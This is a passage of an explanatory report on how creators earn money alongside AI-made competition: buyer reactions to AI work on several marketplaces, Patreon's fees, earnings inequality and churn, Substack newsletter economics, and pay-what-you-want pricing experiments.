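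The study ends in March 2023, shortly before Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images. The losses might have been smaller with those controls in place, or larger as image generators improved.

### When buyers punish AI and when they switch to it

Buyers seem more likely to penalize AI use when they can't inspect what they are paying for. A Kickstarter backer must rely on the creator's promises, and heavy use of AI may make her doubt that the creator can deliver. A customer on the stock-image site can see the whole picture before downloading it, so he has less need to guess at the creator's skill. Steam is in between, since players can watch a trailer but don't know whether a game will still be fun after ten hours.

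Letting buyers inspect AI work helps it sell only if the work is good enough. Customers of both CGTrader and the stock-image site are mostly professionals buying for a project, but the two groups responded very differently to AI work. A picture for a news article only has to look right, while a 3D model has to work in other software or print in one piece. The stock-image result may therefore be a better guide to how professional buyers will behave once AI tools improve.

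Fans could behave differently from other buyers. Someone who follows an illustrator on Pixiv may care very much who drew a picture, whereas a journalist who needs a picture of a petrol station has no attachment to the photographer. None of these markets provides a direct test of that attachment.

Low quality can also produce the same pattern as dislike of AI when buyers don't know that AI was involved. People usually can't tell whether AI wrote a phone app's code. Yet after AI coding agents spread, the number of new apps grew rapidly while fewer apps attracted more than ten reviews, according to unpublished work by Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis that Rogelberg describes. Zhang stressed that the result was not causal. He suspected that many of the new apps came from inexperienced people and were worse, although buyers may also have avoided obviously AI-made ones.

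A cleaner test would compare sales of the same product before and after it was labeled. fragwyz checked old copies of Steam store pages and found that 22% of the AI games with significant revenue had added their disclosure after release, in one case 20 months later. If sales of such a game fell when the disclosure appeared, compared with similar games of the same age, low quality could not be the reason, because the game had not changed. The test would still miss players who had learned about the AI from the news, and a developer might add the disclosure just as a scandal broke.

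Customers of the stock-image site lose any downloads they don't use, so those who refused AI images would usually buy from a human seller instead. The site lets them filter out AI images, and choosing human-made images this way would send about $1 per download to a human seller at no extra cost to the customer. It is hard to think of an easier way to support human work, but human sales on the site still fell by about a third.

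## What Patreon's payment records show

Patreon users pay creators they already follow, usually every month, whereas people mostly buy stock images and computer games from strangers. Patreon's records are therefore a better guide than sales of those products to how much money fans' attachment to a creator can raise. The records contain amounts and dates but not motives, so they can't show how many patrons pay because they dislike AI.

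### From a $10 pledge to a creator's income

When a fan joins a $10 tier in a web browser, Patreon deducts a platform fee and a card processing fee. The standard platform fee is 10%, though Patreon says it varies with the creator's plan. Card processing in the United States typically costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the creator keeps $8.41. On a $5 pledge she keeps about $4.05, a slightly smaller share, because the 30-cent charge is fixed.

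Apple takes a much larger cut than the card companies do when a fan joins through the iPhone app. It treats memberships as digital goods and charges 30%, or 15% once a subscription has lasted more than a year, according to MacTrast (2026). Patreon adds no processing fee to these purchases.

| How the fan pays $10 | Apple | Card processing | Patreon | Creator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | $0 | $0.59 | $1.00 | $8.41 |
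| iPhone app, first year | $3.00 | $0 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| iPhone app, after a year | $1.50 | $0 | $1.00 | $7.50 |
| Web link in the US app, if Apple could charge 15% | $1.50 | $0.59 | $1.00 | $6.91 |

These sums assume that the creator absorbs Apple's fee and that Patreon takes its 10% from the full price. Creators can instead charge more in the app, but this one would have to charge about $14 to keep the $8.41 she gets from a $10 pledge on the web.

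In the United States, Patreon's app can send fans to a web page to pay. Patreon added these links after a federal judge ruled in 2025 that Apple had violated an earlier court order by not letting developers tell users about other ways to pay, according to Net Influencer. In mid-November 2026, Apple still collected no commission on these purchases, Indie Tooling reports in *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). That may change, because the Supreme Court will hear the case on January 11, 2027, and Apple has proposed a commission of up to 15%, as Mendes (2026) reports in *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*. In the European Union, Apple moved all developers on October 1 to a single set of terms that includes a commission on digital goods (Apple, 2026).

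Apple has changed when fans pay as well as how much reaches the creator. Patreon used to let creators charge for each new work, or charge all their members on the first of the month. Apple's payment system doesn't support some of these methods, and Apple gave Patreon until November 2026 to move every creator to ordinary subscriptions. Patreon had little choice, since Apple had blocked an update to its app in late 2025, according to Engadget's *Patreon creators have to switch to subscription billing by November*. Only 4% of creators were still using the old methods in January, MacTrast reports, but the change could be difficult for them. A comic artist who charged $3 a chapter could spend three months on a chapter and charge fans only when it came out. With a monthly subscription, she has to publish more regularly or charge fans for months when she publishes nothing.

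Some pledges never turn into income because the fan's card fails. Patreon then suspends the fan's access and retries the card for about 30 days before moving them to a free membership. The earnings figure on a creator's page is therefore an estimate, which rises and falls during the month as payments go through or fail.

### Why the average is a poor guide

By August 2025, Patreon had paid creators more than $10 billion, most of it after 2020. In *Quantifying the Creator Economy*, El Sanyoura and Anderson (2022) put the total from 2013 to the end of 2020 at just over $2 billion. Podcasters earned $629 million on Patreon in 2025.

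More than 300,000 creators earn money on Patreon (Stan, 2026, *Patreon lays off 20% of staff, and dances around AI*). Patreon pays them about $2 billion a year, which would be about $560 a month each if divided equally. Wong, Ayyagari and Bafana (2025) count more than 25 million paid memberships, so the average creator would have about 80 members, each paying a little under $7 a month.

Very few creators resemble her. *Life in Patreonia* (Hecker, 2023) analysed more than 100,000 Patreon projects and found that the median project made $25 a month, while the top ones made hundreds of thousands. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone earns the same, to 1, where one person earns everything. Patreon's was 0.84, higher than any country's.

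*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the distribution of earnings. It uses official earnings data bought from Patreon for March 2018, March 2021 and March 2024, and covers creators who earned more than $10 in the month and used at most one social media platform besides Patreon.

| Other platform | Median monthly earnings | Mean | A quarter earned more than |
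|---|---|---|---|
| None | $57 | $278 | $154 |
| Twitter | $72 | $373 | $215 |
| Instagram | $59 | $226 | $142 |
| YouTube | $47 | $250 | $119 |
| Facebook | $47 | $149 | $99 |
| Twitch | $46 | $198 | $105 |

Among creators with no other platform, mean monthly earnings on Patreon are almost five times the median because a few people earn so much. The highest earner made $211,321 in one month, as much as about 3,700 median creators. A songwriter who lost $5,000 a year in licence fees would need $417 a month from Patreon to replace them, and three-quarters of this group earned far less than that.

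The sample leaves out creators who earned $10 or less, so the median for everyone with a Patreon page must be lower. It also leaves out creators who use several social media platforms, and these may include many of the most successful. For many of those who remain, Patreon is a sideline. A YouTuber who makes $47 a month on Patreon may earn far more from advertising.

Strauss and colleagues give their sample size as 104,719, but the counts in their table add up to 201,079. Their July 2026 version contains both figures and doesn't explain the difference. The table combines all three years, so the smaller number may refer to 2024 alone. That would be plausible, since about half of the Twitter creators' records and 62% of the YouTube creators' records come from that year.

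A more serious problem is that about a third of the earnings figures in the full dataset were missing. Creators can hide their earnings, and those with many paying members are the most likely to do so. Dropping these creators would have made earnings on Patreon look more equal than they are. Strauss and colleagues instead estimated the missing figures from each creator's number of paid and free members, type of work, use of adult content and the year.

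When tested on creators whose earnings were known, this method was wrong by an average of $81 a month. That is more than the median creator earned, although errors for high earners probably account for much of the average. The estimates are good enough to show that a few creators earn most of the money, but the exact medians are less certain than they look.

### What the power law means

Strauss and colleagues found that much of the income distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the number of people earning above a given income falls by the same proportion each time that income doubles. The exponent, which determines how quickly the number falls, was close to 2 on most platforms. With an exponent of exactly 2, half as many people earn at least $200 as earn at least $100, and a quarter as many earn at least $400.

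If incomes follow this law exactly, then out of 1,000 creators who each earn at least $100 a month, 100 earn at least $1,000, ten at least $10,000 and one at least $100,000. The amounts in the last column below are also derived from this law.

| Monthly earnings | Number of creators | What they earn together |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to $1,000 | 900 | About $230,000 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 90 | About $230,000 |
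| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9 | About $230,000 |

The nine people in the bottom row together earn as much as the 900 in the top row. Even excluding the one creator who earns over $100,000, the best-paid tenth receives two-thirds of the money. If disgust with AI led fans to increase every pledge by 10%, two-thirds of the extra money would go to creators who already earn at least $1,000 a month.

A higher exponent means fewer large incomes. With an exponent of 3, ten of the 1,000 creators would earn $1,000 or more, and probably none would earn $10,000. In 2024 the exponent was 2.24 for creators with no other platform, which implies that about 57 of the 1,000 would earn at least $1,000. For YouTubers it was about 1.8, which implies about 158. YouTubers' incomes were also more unequal, and their median was lower than that of most groups.

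On most platforms, the highest incomes were smaller than the power law predicts. The law fitted about half of the creators on Twitch and YouTube but only the top 5% on Twitter. For creators with no other platform, different methods of estimating the exponent gave different answers in 2018 and 2021. The example therefore represents Patreon's inequality fairly but exaggerates what the top earners make.

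Strauss and colleagues suggest that the inequality arises because popular creators gain new followers more easily. In their model, some new followers choose a creator at random, and the rest choose in proportion to each creator's existing following. Suppose one podcaster has 900 followers and another has 100. Of the next ten people who choose by popularity, nine would be expected to follow the first podcaster, compared with five if they chose at random.

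If a share γ of new followers choose at random, the exponent is

α = 1 + 1 / (1 − γ).

The exponent is 2 when everyone chooses by popularity (γ = 0) and 3 when half choose at random. Even then, early arrivals have a large advantage. A creator who joined when the platform had 1% of its current number of creators would have about nine times the following of one who joined when it had 25%.

The model never produces an exponent below 2, but the exponents for YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook in 2024 were all between 1.8 and 1.94. Something else must have made those earnings even more unequal than popularity alone would. Some creators may be much better than others, or have richer fans. Adult material also complicates the comparison, because 58% of the creators who used only Twitter in 2024 made adult material, and their customers may be unusually willing to pay.

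Exponents on those four platforms generally fell between 2018 and 2024, so earnings became more concentrated. Instagram's fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to below 1.9. The trend would fit with a growing role for recommendation algorithms that favour popular accounts, but Strauss and colleagues say in the journal version, published in July 2026, that audiences' willingness to pay may matter just as much.

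Inequality also differs by type of work. It was highest in animation and podcasting and lower in music, comics and writing. Strauss and colleagues suspect that the highest-earning musicians, comic artists and writers don't join Patreon at all. Their absence would make Patreon earnings in those fields more equal without raising what middle earners make.

El Sanyoura and Anderson, who had records of every pledge from 2013 to 2020, also found rising concentration. The Gini coefficient among creators working on the same topic doubled from 0.30 in 2015 to 0.60 in 2020. They are still more hopeful about the platform. Total earnings grew greatly at every level of income, and small creators' audiences grew proportionally faster than large creators' audiences. That growth may matter more than her share of the total to a creator deciding whether to start a Patreon page, but whether Patreon can support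 most of the people who lose licence fees depends on both the growth and how the money is distributed.

### How long patrons stay

Membership income lasts only as long as members keep paying, whereas a licence fee can arrive years after the work was finished. Suppose a writer has 100 members and 5% of them leave each month. If nobody new joins, she has 54 left after a year. To stay at 100, she has to find five new members every month, which is hard if most of her readers have already decided not to pay.

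Nobody outside Patreon can say whether 5% is realistic. El Sanyoura and Anderson report churn (the share of paying supporters who stop) only as a difference from the platform's average, which they don't disclose. They found, for example, that the share of pledges lasting at least twelve months was 33.5 percentage points lower than the share lasting at least one month. If 90% lasted at least a month, 56.5% would last at least a year.

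Some kinds of creators can rely on their members more than others. El Sanyoura and Anderson call a patron loyal if they are still paying the same creator three months later. Loyalty was 6.7 percentage points above average for podcasters, 3.9 points above for writers and 1.9 points above for musicians, but 2.6 points below for visual artists and 9.5 points below for game makers. Podcasters and writers therefore have the best chance of living on memberships. Illustrators, who already face strong competition from AI on stock-image sites and Pixiv, have to replace their members more often.

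Pledges that had lasted two years were also over 24 percentage points more likely to survive the next three months than pledges made a month earlier. Part of this gap exists because the people most likely to leave have already gone. Still, a creator with many long-standing members has a safer income than one with the same number of new members, and a creator who starts a page just after losing her licensing income has only new members at first.

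Among patrons supporting the same number of creators, the biggest spenders were about 10 points less loyal than the smallest. But when El Sanyoura and Anderson compared patrons of the same creator, those in expensive tiers were about 3 points more loyal than those in cheap ones. Both can be true because creators who attract large pledges also tend to lose members faster. Patrons may join an expensive page for a month or two to get something specific and then leave. A creator could therefore raise her prices and end up with a less stable income, even though her highest-paying fans are her most loyal.

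### Whether new pledges replace old ones

If fans had a fixed budget for supporting creators, a campaign that persuaded them to support more human artists would mostly move money from one artist to another. El Sanyoura and Anderson tested this in several steps:

1. They found patrons who had added at least one new pledge within three months.
2. They measured how often these patrons dropped each of the pledges they already had, and how much less they paid.
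3. They measured the same things for patrons who added no new pledge, since some people would have left anyway.
4. They compared the two groups.

An existing pledge was only 1.8 percentage points more likely to end if the patron had added a new one, and its creator lost an extra 32 cents on average. If a patron who already supports three creators pledges $10 a month to a fourth, the first three would together lose about 95 cents, so roughly $9 of the $10 would be new money. Total spending rose after a new pledge even among people who already supported ten creators.

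This is the most encouraging finding in the payment records for anyone who hopes that fans will pay more. Its main weakness is that people choose when to add a pledge. Someone who has just had a pay rise may add a new pledge and keep all his old ones, while someone short of money does neither. If an appeal persuaded people to pledge who otherwise wouldn't have, they might have to cut back elsewhere. The records also cover only Patreon. A patron who pays a novelist $10 a month may buy one fewer novel by another writer, whose lost royalties would not appear in the records.

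Only about 40% of the largest creators' patrons also paid someone else, compared with about 90% of the smallest creators' patrons. A famous podcaster who brings fans to Patreon therefore raises total payments a great deal but helps other creators very little. The highest-earning creators also received more per pledge, almost $15 on average, compared with $2 for the lowest-earning.

El Sanyoura and Anderson did not know what benefits each pledge bought, so they couldn't separate gifts from purchases. Their data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, when most people hadn't heard of generative AI. Fans who are angry about AI might be more loyal than these earlier fans, or they might pledge once as a protest and soon leave.

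### Where patrons come from

Until recently, Patreon did little to help creators find an audience. During the period El Sanyoura and Anderson studied, it did not recommend creators, so people reached a creator's page by searching for it or following a link from another site.

This leaves Patreon income exposed to decisions by companies that aren't involved in the payments. Clark reports that social media feeds show people less and less from the accounts they follow, so creators may lose touch with fans they already have. In a survey of 1,000 American creators, 78% said that algorithms affect what they make and 70% said their income on major platforms was unpredictable, according to Net Influencer's *Patreon 2025 State of Create Report*. Patreon paid for the survey and had an interest in those answers because it sells itself as the alternative to those platforms, though creators who depend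 on recommendations do have good reason to complain about them.

AI work could therefore reduce fan payments even if no patron pays for it. If AI videos and songs draw as much attention away from human creators on YouTube or TikTok as AI images did on Pixiv, those creators will have fewer viewers who might become paying members.

Patreon has started to build its own ways to help creators find an audience. In August 2026 it announced a tool that cuts creators' videos into short clips for sharing on sites such as TikTok, and began testing previews of paid videos. It also changed its recommendations, which had tended to favour larger creators, according to the Ukrainian report *Patreon запускає 30 нових функцій для авторів* (Сизов, 2026). If the new system sends more people to small creators, earnings could become a little less concentrated. However, the clips still depend on TikTok's algorithm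 to reach new people.

### Patreon's position in 2026

A month before it announced those features, Patreon laid off 93 people, about 20% of its staff. Hypebot's *Patreon’s Direct-to-Fan Business Is Growing. Its Workforce Is Shrinking* (2026) calls these the biggest cuts in the company's history. Stan reports that chief executive Jack Conte called the core business "healthy and strong" and said payments were growing steadily each month. He blamed the layoffs on a market that had changed profoundly in six months. He denied that AI was replacing the laid-off staff, but said it had "fundamentally transformed" how the company works.

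Conte's account may well be right, because payments to creators can grow while Patreon itself spends more than it can afford. A 10% fee on $2 billion of payments would bring in about $200 million a year, which has to cover staff, software and new features.

The layoffs matter to creators mainly because so many of them rely on one company, Patreon, which could raise its fee if it needed more money. On a $10 web pledge, an increase from 10% to 15% would cut the creator's income from $8.41 to $7.91. She could move to another service but would probably have to persuade each member to sign up and enter card details again, and some would not bother.

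## Substack and paid newsletters

Writers on Substack, a newsletter platform that began in 2017, can charge for the work itself by sending some posts only to paying subscribers, whereas Patreon members often pay for extras around free work. A paywall prevents much of the free-riding, but writers still need a steady supply of new readers to replace subscribers who cancel.

### From a free list to an income

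A newsletter usually starts as a free mailing list, for which Substack charges nothing. When the writer adds a paid tier, she sets a monthly and a yearly price, and Substack keeps 10% of what subscribers pay. The minimums in US dollars are $5 a month and $30 a year, according to Inferse's *Substack in 2026*. Backlinko puts the charge by Stripe, the payment processor, at 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, with another 0.5% on recurring payments. From a $5 monthly payment, Substack gets 50 cents, Stripe gets 47 cents and the writer keeps $4.03, almost exactly what she would keep from a $5 pledge on Patreon.

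A reader who pays $50 for a year triggers the 30-cent charge once instead of twelve times, and the writer keeps $43. That is more than she would get from a monthly subscriber who left after ten months.

Substack's co-founder Hamish McKenzie wrote that a thousand people paying $5 a month would bring a writer more than $50,000 a year, as Nieman Lab (2021) reported. After Stripe's charges, the sum is about $48,400. But it is hard to find a thousand readers who will pay. Figures for three growing newsletters in *The Numbers Don't Show a Substack Collapse*, a defence of the platform, imply that about 1.4%, 4% and 9% of their readers pay. The Italian journalist Selvaggia Lucarelli has about 230,000 readers, of whom over 10,000 pay, according to *The newsletter boom* (O'Sullivan, 2026). These newsletters are all successful, so typical conversion rates may well be lower.

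Sacra's *Depth Over Frequency on Substack* cites models in which a typical paid newsletter loses 50% to 60% of its paying subscribers in a year, or roughly 6% a month. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements. The table shows what a writer with 10,000 readers and a $5 monthly price would need at that churn rate and at half that rate.

| | 2% of readers pay | 5% of readers pay |
|---|---|---|
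| Paying subscribers | 200 | 500 |
| Writer's monthly income after fees | $806 | $2,015 |
| New payers needed each month at 3% churn | 6 | 15 |
| New payers needed each month at 6% churn | 12 | 30 |
| New free readers needed each month at 3% churn | 300 | 300 |
| New free readers needed each month at 6% churn | 600 | 600 |

The last two rows assume that new paying subscribers come from new sign-ups, who convert at the same rate as earlier readers. The number of sign-ups needed is the same in both columns because the more persuasive writer has more paying subscribers to replace but also converts more of her sign-ups. Converting more readers raises her income, but only lower churn reduces the number of new sign-ups she needs.

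If the writer with 500 payers finds 600 new readers a month and nobody leaves her list, it grows from 10,000 to 17,200 in a year. She still has 500 payers, so her conversion rate drops from 5% to 2.9% while her income stays the same. A falling conversion rate is therefore poor evidence that readers have become less willing to pay.

In the long run, the number of payers settles at

new payers per month ÷ monthly churn.

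A newsletter that gains 30 paying subscribers a month and loses 6% of its total each month levels off at 500. If sign-ups then halve to 15 a month, the total falls to about 370 after a year and eventually approaches 250, even though subscribers stay as long as before.

This also affects whether she should stay on Substack. *Substack challenger beehiiv expects revenue to nearly double on newsletter boom* (Singh, 2026) reports that Beehiiv, a rival, charges a flat fee instead of a percentage. Leaving would save the writer with 500 payers $250 a month, before she pays the new service, but she would be worse off if she ended up with fewer than 445 payers. Substack recommends newsletters to its users, so she could gain fewer new readers if she left. Sean Highkin, who writes about basketball, says he makes "significantly more money" since moving to another service, Ghost, but he also credits Substack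 with much of his early growth, according to Slashdot's *Writers Are Fleeing the Substack Tax*. The percentage fee gives writers who already have a large audience the strongest reason to leave.

### How much readers pay in total

Many of the figures in circulation about Substack are outside estimates or have no clear origin. The best-supported ones are mostly from 2025.

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
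|---|---|---|
| Paid subscriptions | More than 5 million | Substack, March 2025 |
| Publications earning money | More than 50,000 | Trade press, March 2025 |
| Payments by readers | About $450 million a year | Outside estimate, July 2025 |
| People earning over $1 million a year | More than 50 | Substack's chief executive, June 2025 |

The figure of five million comes from Substack's own announcement, *5 million*. It counts subscriptions, and one reader can hold several. O'Sullivan gives a much higher total of 8.4 million for early 2026 but cites no source. Johnson (2026) points out in *Why everyone in media is freaking out about Substack* that McKenzie was still citing five million in interviews in November 2026.

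The count of publications is from Tubefilter's *Substack passes 5 million paid subscribers* (2025). Everything PR News reports that the number had risen to nearly 100,000 by April 2026, but attributes this figure to industry tracking rather than Substack.

The payments figure is the least certain. Asplund reports in *Substack at $45M/year* that the research firm Sacra estimated Substack was earning $45 million a year from its 10% cut, which implies that readers were paying about $450 million. Everything PR News gives the same $450 million as writers' earnings in 2025, which makes an estimate look like a record of payments. If the estimate is about right, Substack's readers pay less than a quarter as much in total as Patreon's members.

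These totals imply an average of about $90 a year per subscription and 100 subscriptions per publication, or $9,000 a year per publication before fees. Chris Best, the chief executive, said on stage that more than 50 people earned over $1 million each (Kalau, 2026, *More than 50 newsletters on Substack are now earning over a million*). Together they took at least $50 million, or 11% of the estimated total, which leaves an average of at most about $8,000 for each of the other publications. The typical publication probably earns much less, since earnings on such platforms are usually heavy-tailed, but Substack has not published the full distribution.

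Some newsletters well below the top still support several people. London Centric, a local news publication, had about 5,000 paying subscribers in May 2026 and could afford two staff besides its founder. At Substack's average price, 5,000 subscriptions would bring in $450,000 a year. *Substack reveals newsletters with most paying subscribers in UK* (Tobitt, 2026) ranks London Centric eighth in the United Kingdom by number of paying subscribers, which implies that few newsletters are that large.

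### What subscribers are buying

Subscriptions to paywalled posts are purchases, and many successful newsletters sell something useful. Finance accounts for 13 of the 50 newsletters on the British list, more than any other topic, and people who pay for investment analysis presumably hope to profit from it. *Substack's app is driving paid subscriptions for creators* (Owens, 2026) describes how the writer Amy Suto gained more than 1,000 paying subscribers by putting freelance job listings behind a paywall. Most of them would presumably cancel if the listings stopped.

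Other writers leave every post free, so any payment that doesn't buy an extra is voluntary support. Tobitt warns that large newsletters without paywalls may rank below smaller ones on the British list, because a smaller share of their readers pay. Many writers combine the two. In *Media Nation by Email*, the media critic Dan Kennedy (2025) says he publishes his commentary free and offers supporters a weekly newsletter with exclusive commentary, photography and music for $6 a month. Substack also lets writers set a higher "founding member" price. If the ordinary price is $50 a year and a reader pays $150 for the same posts, $100 of that is support.

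In *The future of media belongs to the Sickos*, Morris and Nir (2026), who write political newsletters, say they think even a purchase can depend on attachment. They observe that one writer's newsletter can cost about as much as a major newspaper, which publishes dozens of stories a day. They also say that many of their readers have little interest in their most technical posts but value the connection with the writers. This is the sellers' account of their own customers, not a survey, but it is consistent with the price, since a reader who wanted only the most news for the money would buy the newspaper.

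Patreon's research found its members about evenly divided between people interested in benefits and people who just wanted to help. Paywalled newsletters probably attract more people who want the benefits. That would make newsletter income safer from free-riding but harder to sustain, because subscribers expect new posts and will probably leave if the writer falls ill or takes a year off to write a book.

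### Whether readers are tired of subscriptions

In late November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the newsletter business was slowing, according to Newsroom America's *Newsletter Boom Under Scrutiny as Substack and Beehiiv Face Doubts* (2026). The Journal cited slower revenue growth at Substack, a missed third-quarter revenue target at Beehiiv and falling open rates (the share of emails that recipients open). Both companies disputed the story. Substack's finance chief, Rishi Garg, said the company was "growing dramatically" but gave no numbers. Beehiiv's chief executive, Tyler Denk, said open rates were steady and the company was having its best quarter ever.

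Beehiiv's results are compatible with both accounts. Singh reported that in January the company expected to nearly double its annual revenue to $50 million, so it could miss a target and still grow quickly. Faisal (2026) reported in *The Newsletter Boom Is Losing Steam* that Beehiiv's sign-ups fell by nearly 22%, but these are probably publishers opening accounts, not readers subscribing to newsletters.

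Substack's lack of new milestone announcements is more telling. It went from four million paid subscriptions to five million in under four months, a pace that would have taken it past ten million by December 2026. Instead, as Johnson notes, it had announced no milestone for 21 months. *The Numbers Don't Show a Substack Collapse* argues that an equally long gap between February 2023 and November 2024 did not mean stagnation. However, Johnson lists a three-million milestone in early 2024, in the middle of that period. The longest earlier gap was about 15 months.

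The same defence of Substack cites an estimate from Similarweb that visits to the platform grew by 41% in the year to June 2026. Visits are free, and they are weak evidence of each writer's prospects if the number of writers also grew. If publications doubled, as the figures from Everything PR News would imply, visits per publication fell by about 30%.

A platform can also gain many new subscriptions without increasing its total if enough existing subscribers cancel. At an event in October 2025, Substack said it had added nearly 500,000 paid subscriptions in three months, according to The Blog Herald's *Substack reported 32 million new subscribers from inside the app*. With five million subscriptions at the start, monthly churn of 3% would remove about 437,000 in that time, and churn of 6% about 847,000. If the half-million counts new subscriptions before cancellations, the total may have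 barely grown or even shrunk.

Writers' own experiences differ widely:

- Taylor Lorenz, a former *Washington Post* columnist, lost a third of her paying subscribers in "the past several months", as Jarvey (2026), in *Peak Newsletter?*, reports.
- Jared Newman's technology newsletter had about as many paying subscribers in October as in January. Newman (2026), in *It's getting harder to sell a newsletter*, says he was not losing people much faster than before, but new ones were harder to find.
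- Morris and Nir each had their best quarter ever for both subscribers and revenue.
- Dozens of political newsletters gained tens of thousands of subscribers each in the year to June 2026, then mostly grew slowly, according to Tharp (2026), in *The political newsletter boom isn't over*. These are total subscribers, most of whom may not pay.

Newman's experience suggests a shortage of new readers, which would hold income down without any rise in churn. If readers were tired of subscriptions, one would expect more of them to cancel. Even Lorenz's loss doesn't require a sudden rise in cancellations, since at 6% monthly churn, a newsletter that gained no new payers would lose a third of its paying subscribers in six or seven months.

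Competition between newsletters or tighter household budgets could cause such a shortage. Readers may also have a limit on how many subscriptions they will hold. Patreon's records are some evidence against a strict limit, since patrons who added a pledge dropped few of their old ones, but those records end in 2020. There is fairly good evidence that growth has slowed, but the evidence that weariness caused the slowdown comes mostly from what writers and a few readers say.

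### AI in the inbox and on the page

AI may be reducing the number of new readers who find newsletters, since people who get an answer from a chatbot don't see the sign-up form. Faisal reports that Beehiiv partly blamed its poor quarter on AI-driven changes to search. According to Newsroom America, Beehiiv also found that in 30 days AI bots made hundreds of millions of requests for material it hosts but sent only 58,000 visits to its sites.

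Email services have also begun to summarise and sort messages with AI. Werdmuller (2026), in *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming*, expects this to turn slower growth into decline, because publishers adopted email to avoid having another company decide what subscribers see. Newsletters that depend on advertising are the most exposed, since advertisers want readers to open the email and click. Tharp earns most of his revenue from advertising. Werdmuller also expects AI tools to get around paywalls, which would bring back the free-riding that paywalls are meant to prevent.

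Evidence on AI-written newsletters is much thinner than that on books. In *I've Been Substacked*, Boyd (2026) complains of "AI gumming up the machine" and describes spending considerable time on a Substack post about insurance that "seemed like" a solid one. This is a single case, but it fits the experiments in which people failed to recognise unlabelled AI work, and readers who don't notice AI writing have no reason to unsubscribe over it.

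A subscriber has more chances to notice AI writing than someone who buys one book, since new posts arrive every week, and she can easily cancel. Her reaction probably depends on what she was paying for. Suto's subscribers may not care whether software compiled the job listings, provided the jobs are real. A reader who pays for one person's judgment, as Morris and Nir believe theirs do, would have good reason to feel cheated. The clearest test would be to compare cancellations at a popular newsletter after it turned out to be AI-written with those at similar newsletters over the same months.

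Readers can also replace a newsletter with their own AI tools instead of subscribing to an AI-written one. Tharp says that newsletters that only collect links are already becoming obsolete as readers set up AI agents to do the same job. He expects original reporting, analysis and data to keep attracting subscribers. A reader who cancels a $5 digest because their own agent makes a better one is not resisting AI, and may spend the $5 on the agent.

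## Payment when nothing is withheld

A writer who leaves every newsletter free depends on readers paying for something they already have. Researchers have studied this kind of generosity mainly through pay-what-you-want pricing, in which the buyer chooses any price, including zero, and the seller must accept it. These studies probably overstate what a request for donations would collect, because a pay-what-you-want buyer has to choose a price, while a reader can scroll past the request.

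### Photographs at a theme park

The best-known trial, first published in *Science* in 2010, took place at a large amusement park that sold visitors photos of themselves on a roller coaster. More than 113,000 riders saw one of four offers, and each offer ran for two days. The purchase rates and payments below come from Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues (2012), in *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets*, and from Marginal Revolution's *“Shared social responsibility” as a path to greater profit?* (2010). The last two columns are calculated from those figures by multiplication.

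| Offer | Riders who took a photo | Average payment | Takings per 1,000 riders | Left after the charity's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.95 | 0.5% | $12.95 | $65 | $65 |
| $12.95, half to charity | 0.57% | $12.95 | $74 | $37 |
| Pay what you want | 8.39% | $0.92 | $77 | $77 |
| Pay what you want, half to charity | 4.49% | $5.33 | $239 | $120 |

Letting riders choose the price attracted about 17 times as many customers but brought in hardly any more money, and the average payment did not quite cover the cost of a print. Promising half of the fixed price to a charity for patients made little difference. When the park let riders choose the price and added the charity promise, the number of customers fell by almost half, but each paid nearly six times as much.

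Stingy riders dropping out could explain some of that increase, but not all of it. Even if the 45 most generous of the 84 people who took a photo under plain pay-what-you-want had paid the entire $77, they would have averaged only $1.72. Some riders must have paid more because of the charity, unless the crowds on those days were very different.

Gneezy and colleagues attribute both changes to self-image. A rider who thinks $5 is the decent amount when sick people benefit would rather go without the photo than pay 50 cents and feel stingy. The researchers also tested the charity offer with a screen that showed each payment to the people waiting in line. The screen made no significant difference, which suggests riders cared more about how they saw themselves than about how others saw them.

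The park gained less than some accounts imply. Flynn (2011), in *Pay What You Want Pricing and Charitable Giving*, puts the profit from the last offer at nearly 20 cents per rider, up from 6 cents at the fixed price. But revenue was only 24 cents per rider, so the 20 cents must include the charity's share. If a print cost about $1 to make, the park kept roughly 7 or 8 cents per rider, and most of the extra money went to the charity.

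*Signaling Virtue*, a later pair of field experiments, again found that people paid more when some of the money went to charity. They paid little more when the charity received 99% than when it received 1%, so a musician could raise her takings by promising a small part of them to charity. It is less clear that buyers would treat the musician herself as a good cause, since Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers did not bid noticeably more to help a game's designer.

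### Boats, restaurants and record labels

Pay-what-you-want did better on a sightseeing boat. The company photographed passengers before they boarded and offered them the print when they returned, at a price that varied between cruises. At $15, 23% of passengers bought it, and at $5, 64% did. When they could name their own price, 55% took the photo and paid an average of $6.43. Revenue per photo printed was about $3.50 under pay-what-you-want, $3.45 at $15 and $3.20 at $5, so the company earned slightly more by letting passengers choose the price. Passengers knew the regular price was $15, which may be why they paid so much more than the riders at the theme park.

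The Vienna restaurant Der Wiener Deewan lets customers pay whatever they like for its buffet as they leave. It served 140 to 160 people a day, and at most three or four of them paid nothing. When it opened, customers paid between €5.50 and €7 on average, about as much as at similar restaurants nearby. Few creators can ask for money in such favourable conditions, since the restaurant's customers have just eaten and pay in front of the owner.

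*A Review of the Empirical Evidence on PWYW Pricing* (Greiff and Egbert, 2018) covers 53 studies, including 16 field experiments. Nearly all the field experiments involved cheap goods, and most lasted only a few days. One seller that tried pay-what-you-want pricing on expensive goods offered holiday packages worth about €137,000 and received about €7,000. Almost half of the buyers paid nothing. Greiff and Egbert also warn that long-running examples are mostly successes, because sellers who lose money this way soon stop.

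How customers hear about an offer can affect what they pay as much as what is for sale. In a two-day hotel promotion that let guests choose their price, those who had booked under the normal terms before learning of it paid €48 on average, while those who booked because of it paid €24. Free work may likewise attract an audience less willing to pay than the creator's existing fans.

Of the studies in the review, the one on Magnatune, an online record label, is closest to a working creator's situation. Magnatune let buyers pay from $5 to $18 for a download and recommended $8. Over 18 months they paid an average of $8.20, but $5 of that was compulsory, so the voluntary part was about $3.20.

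### *In Rainbows*

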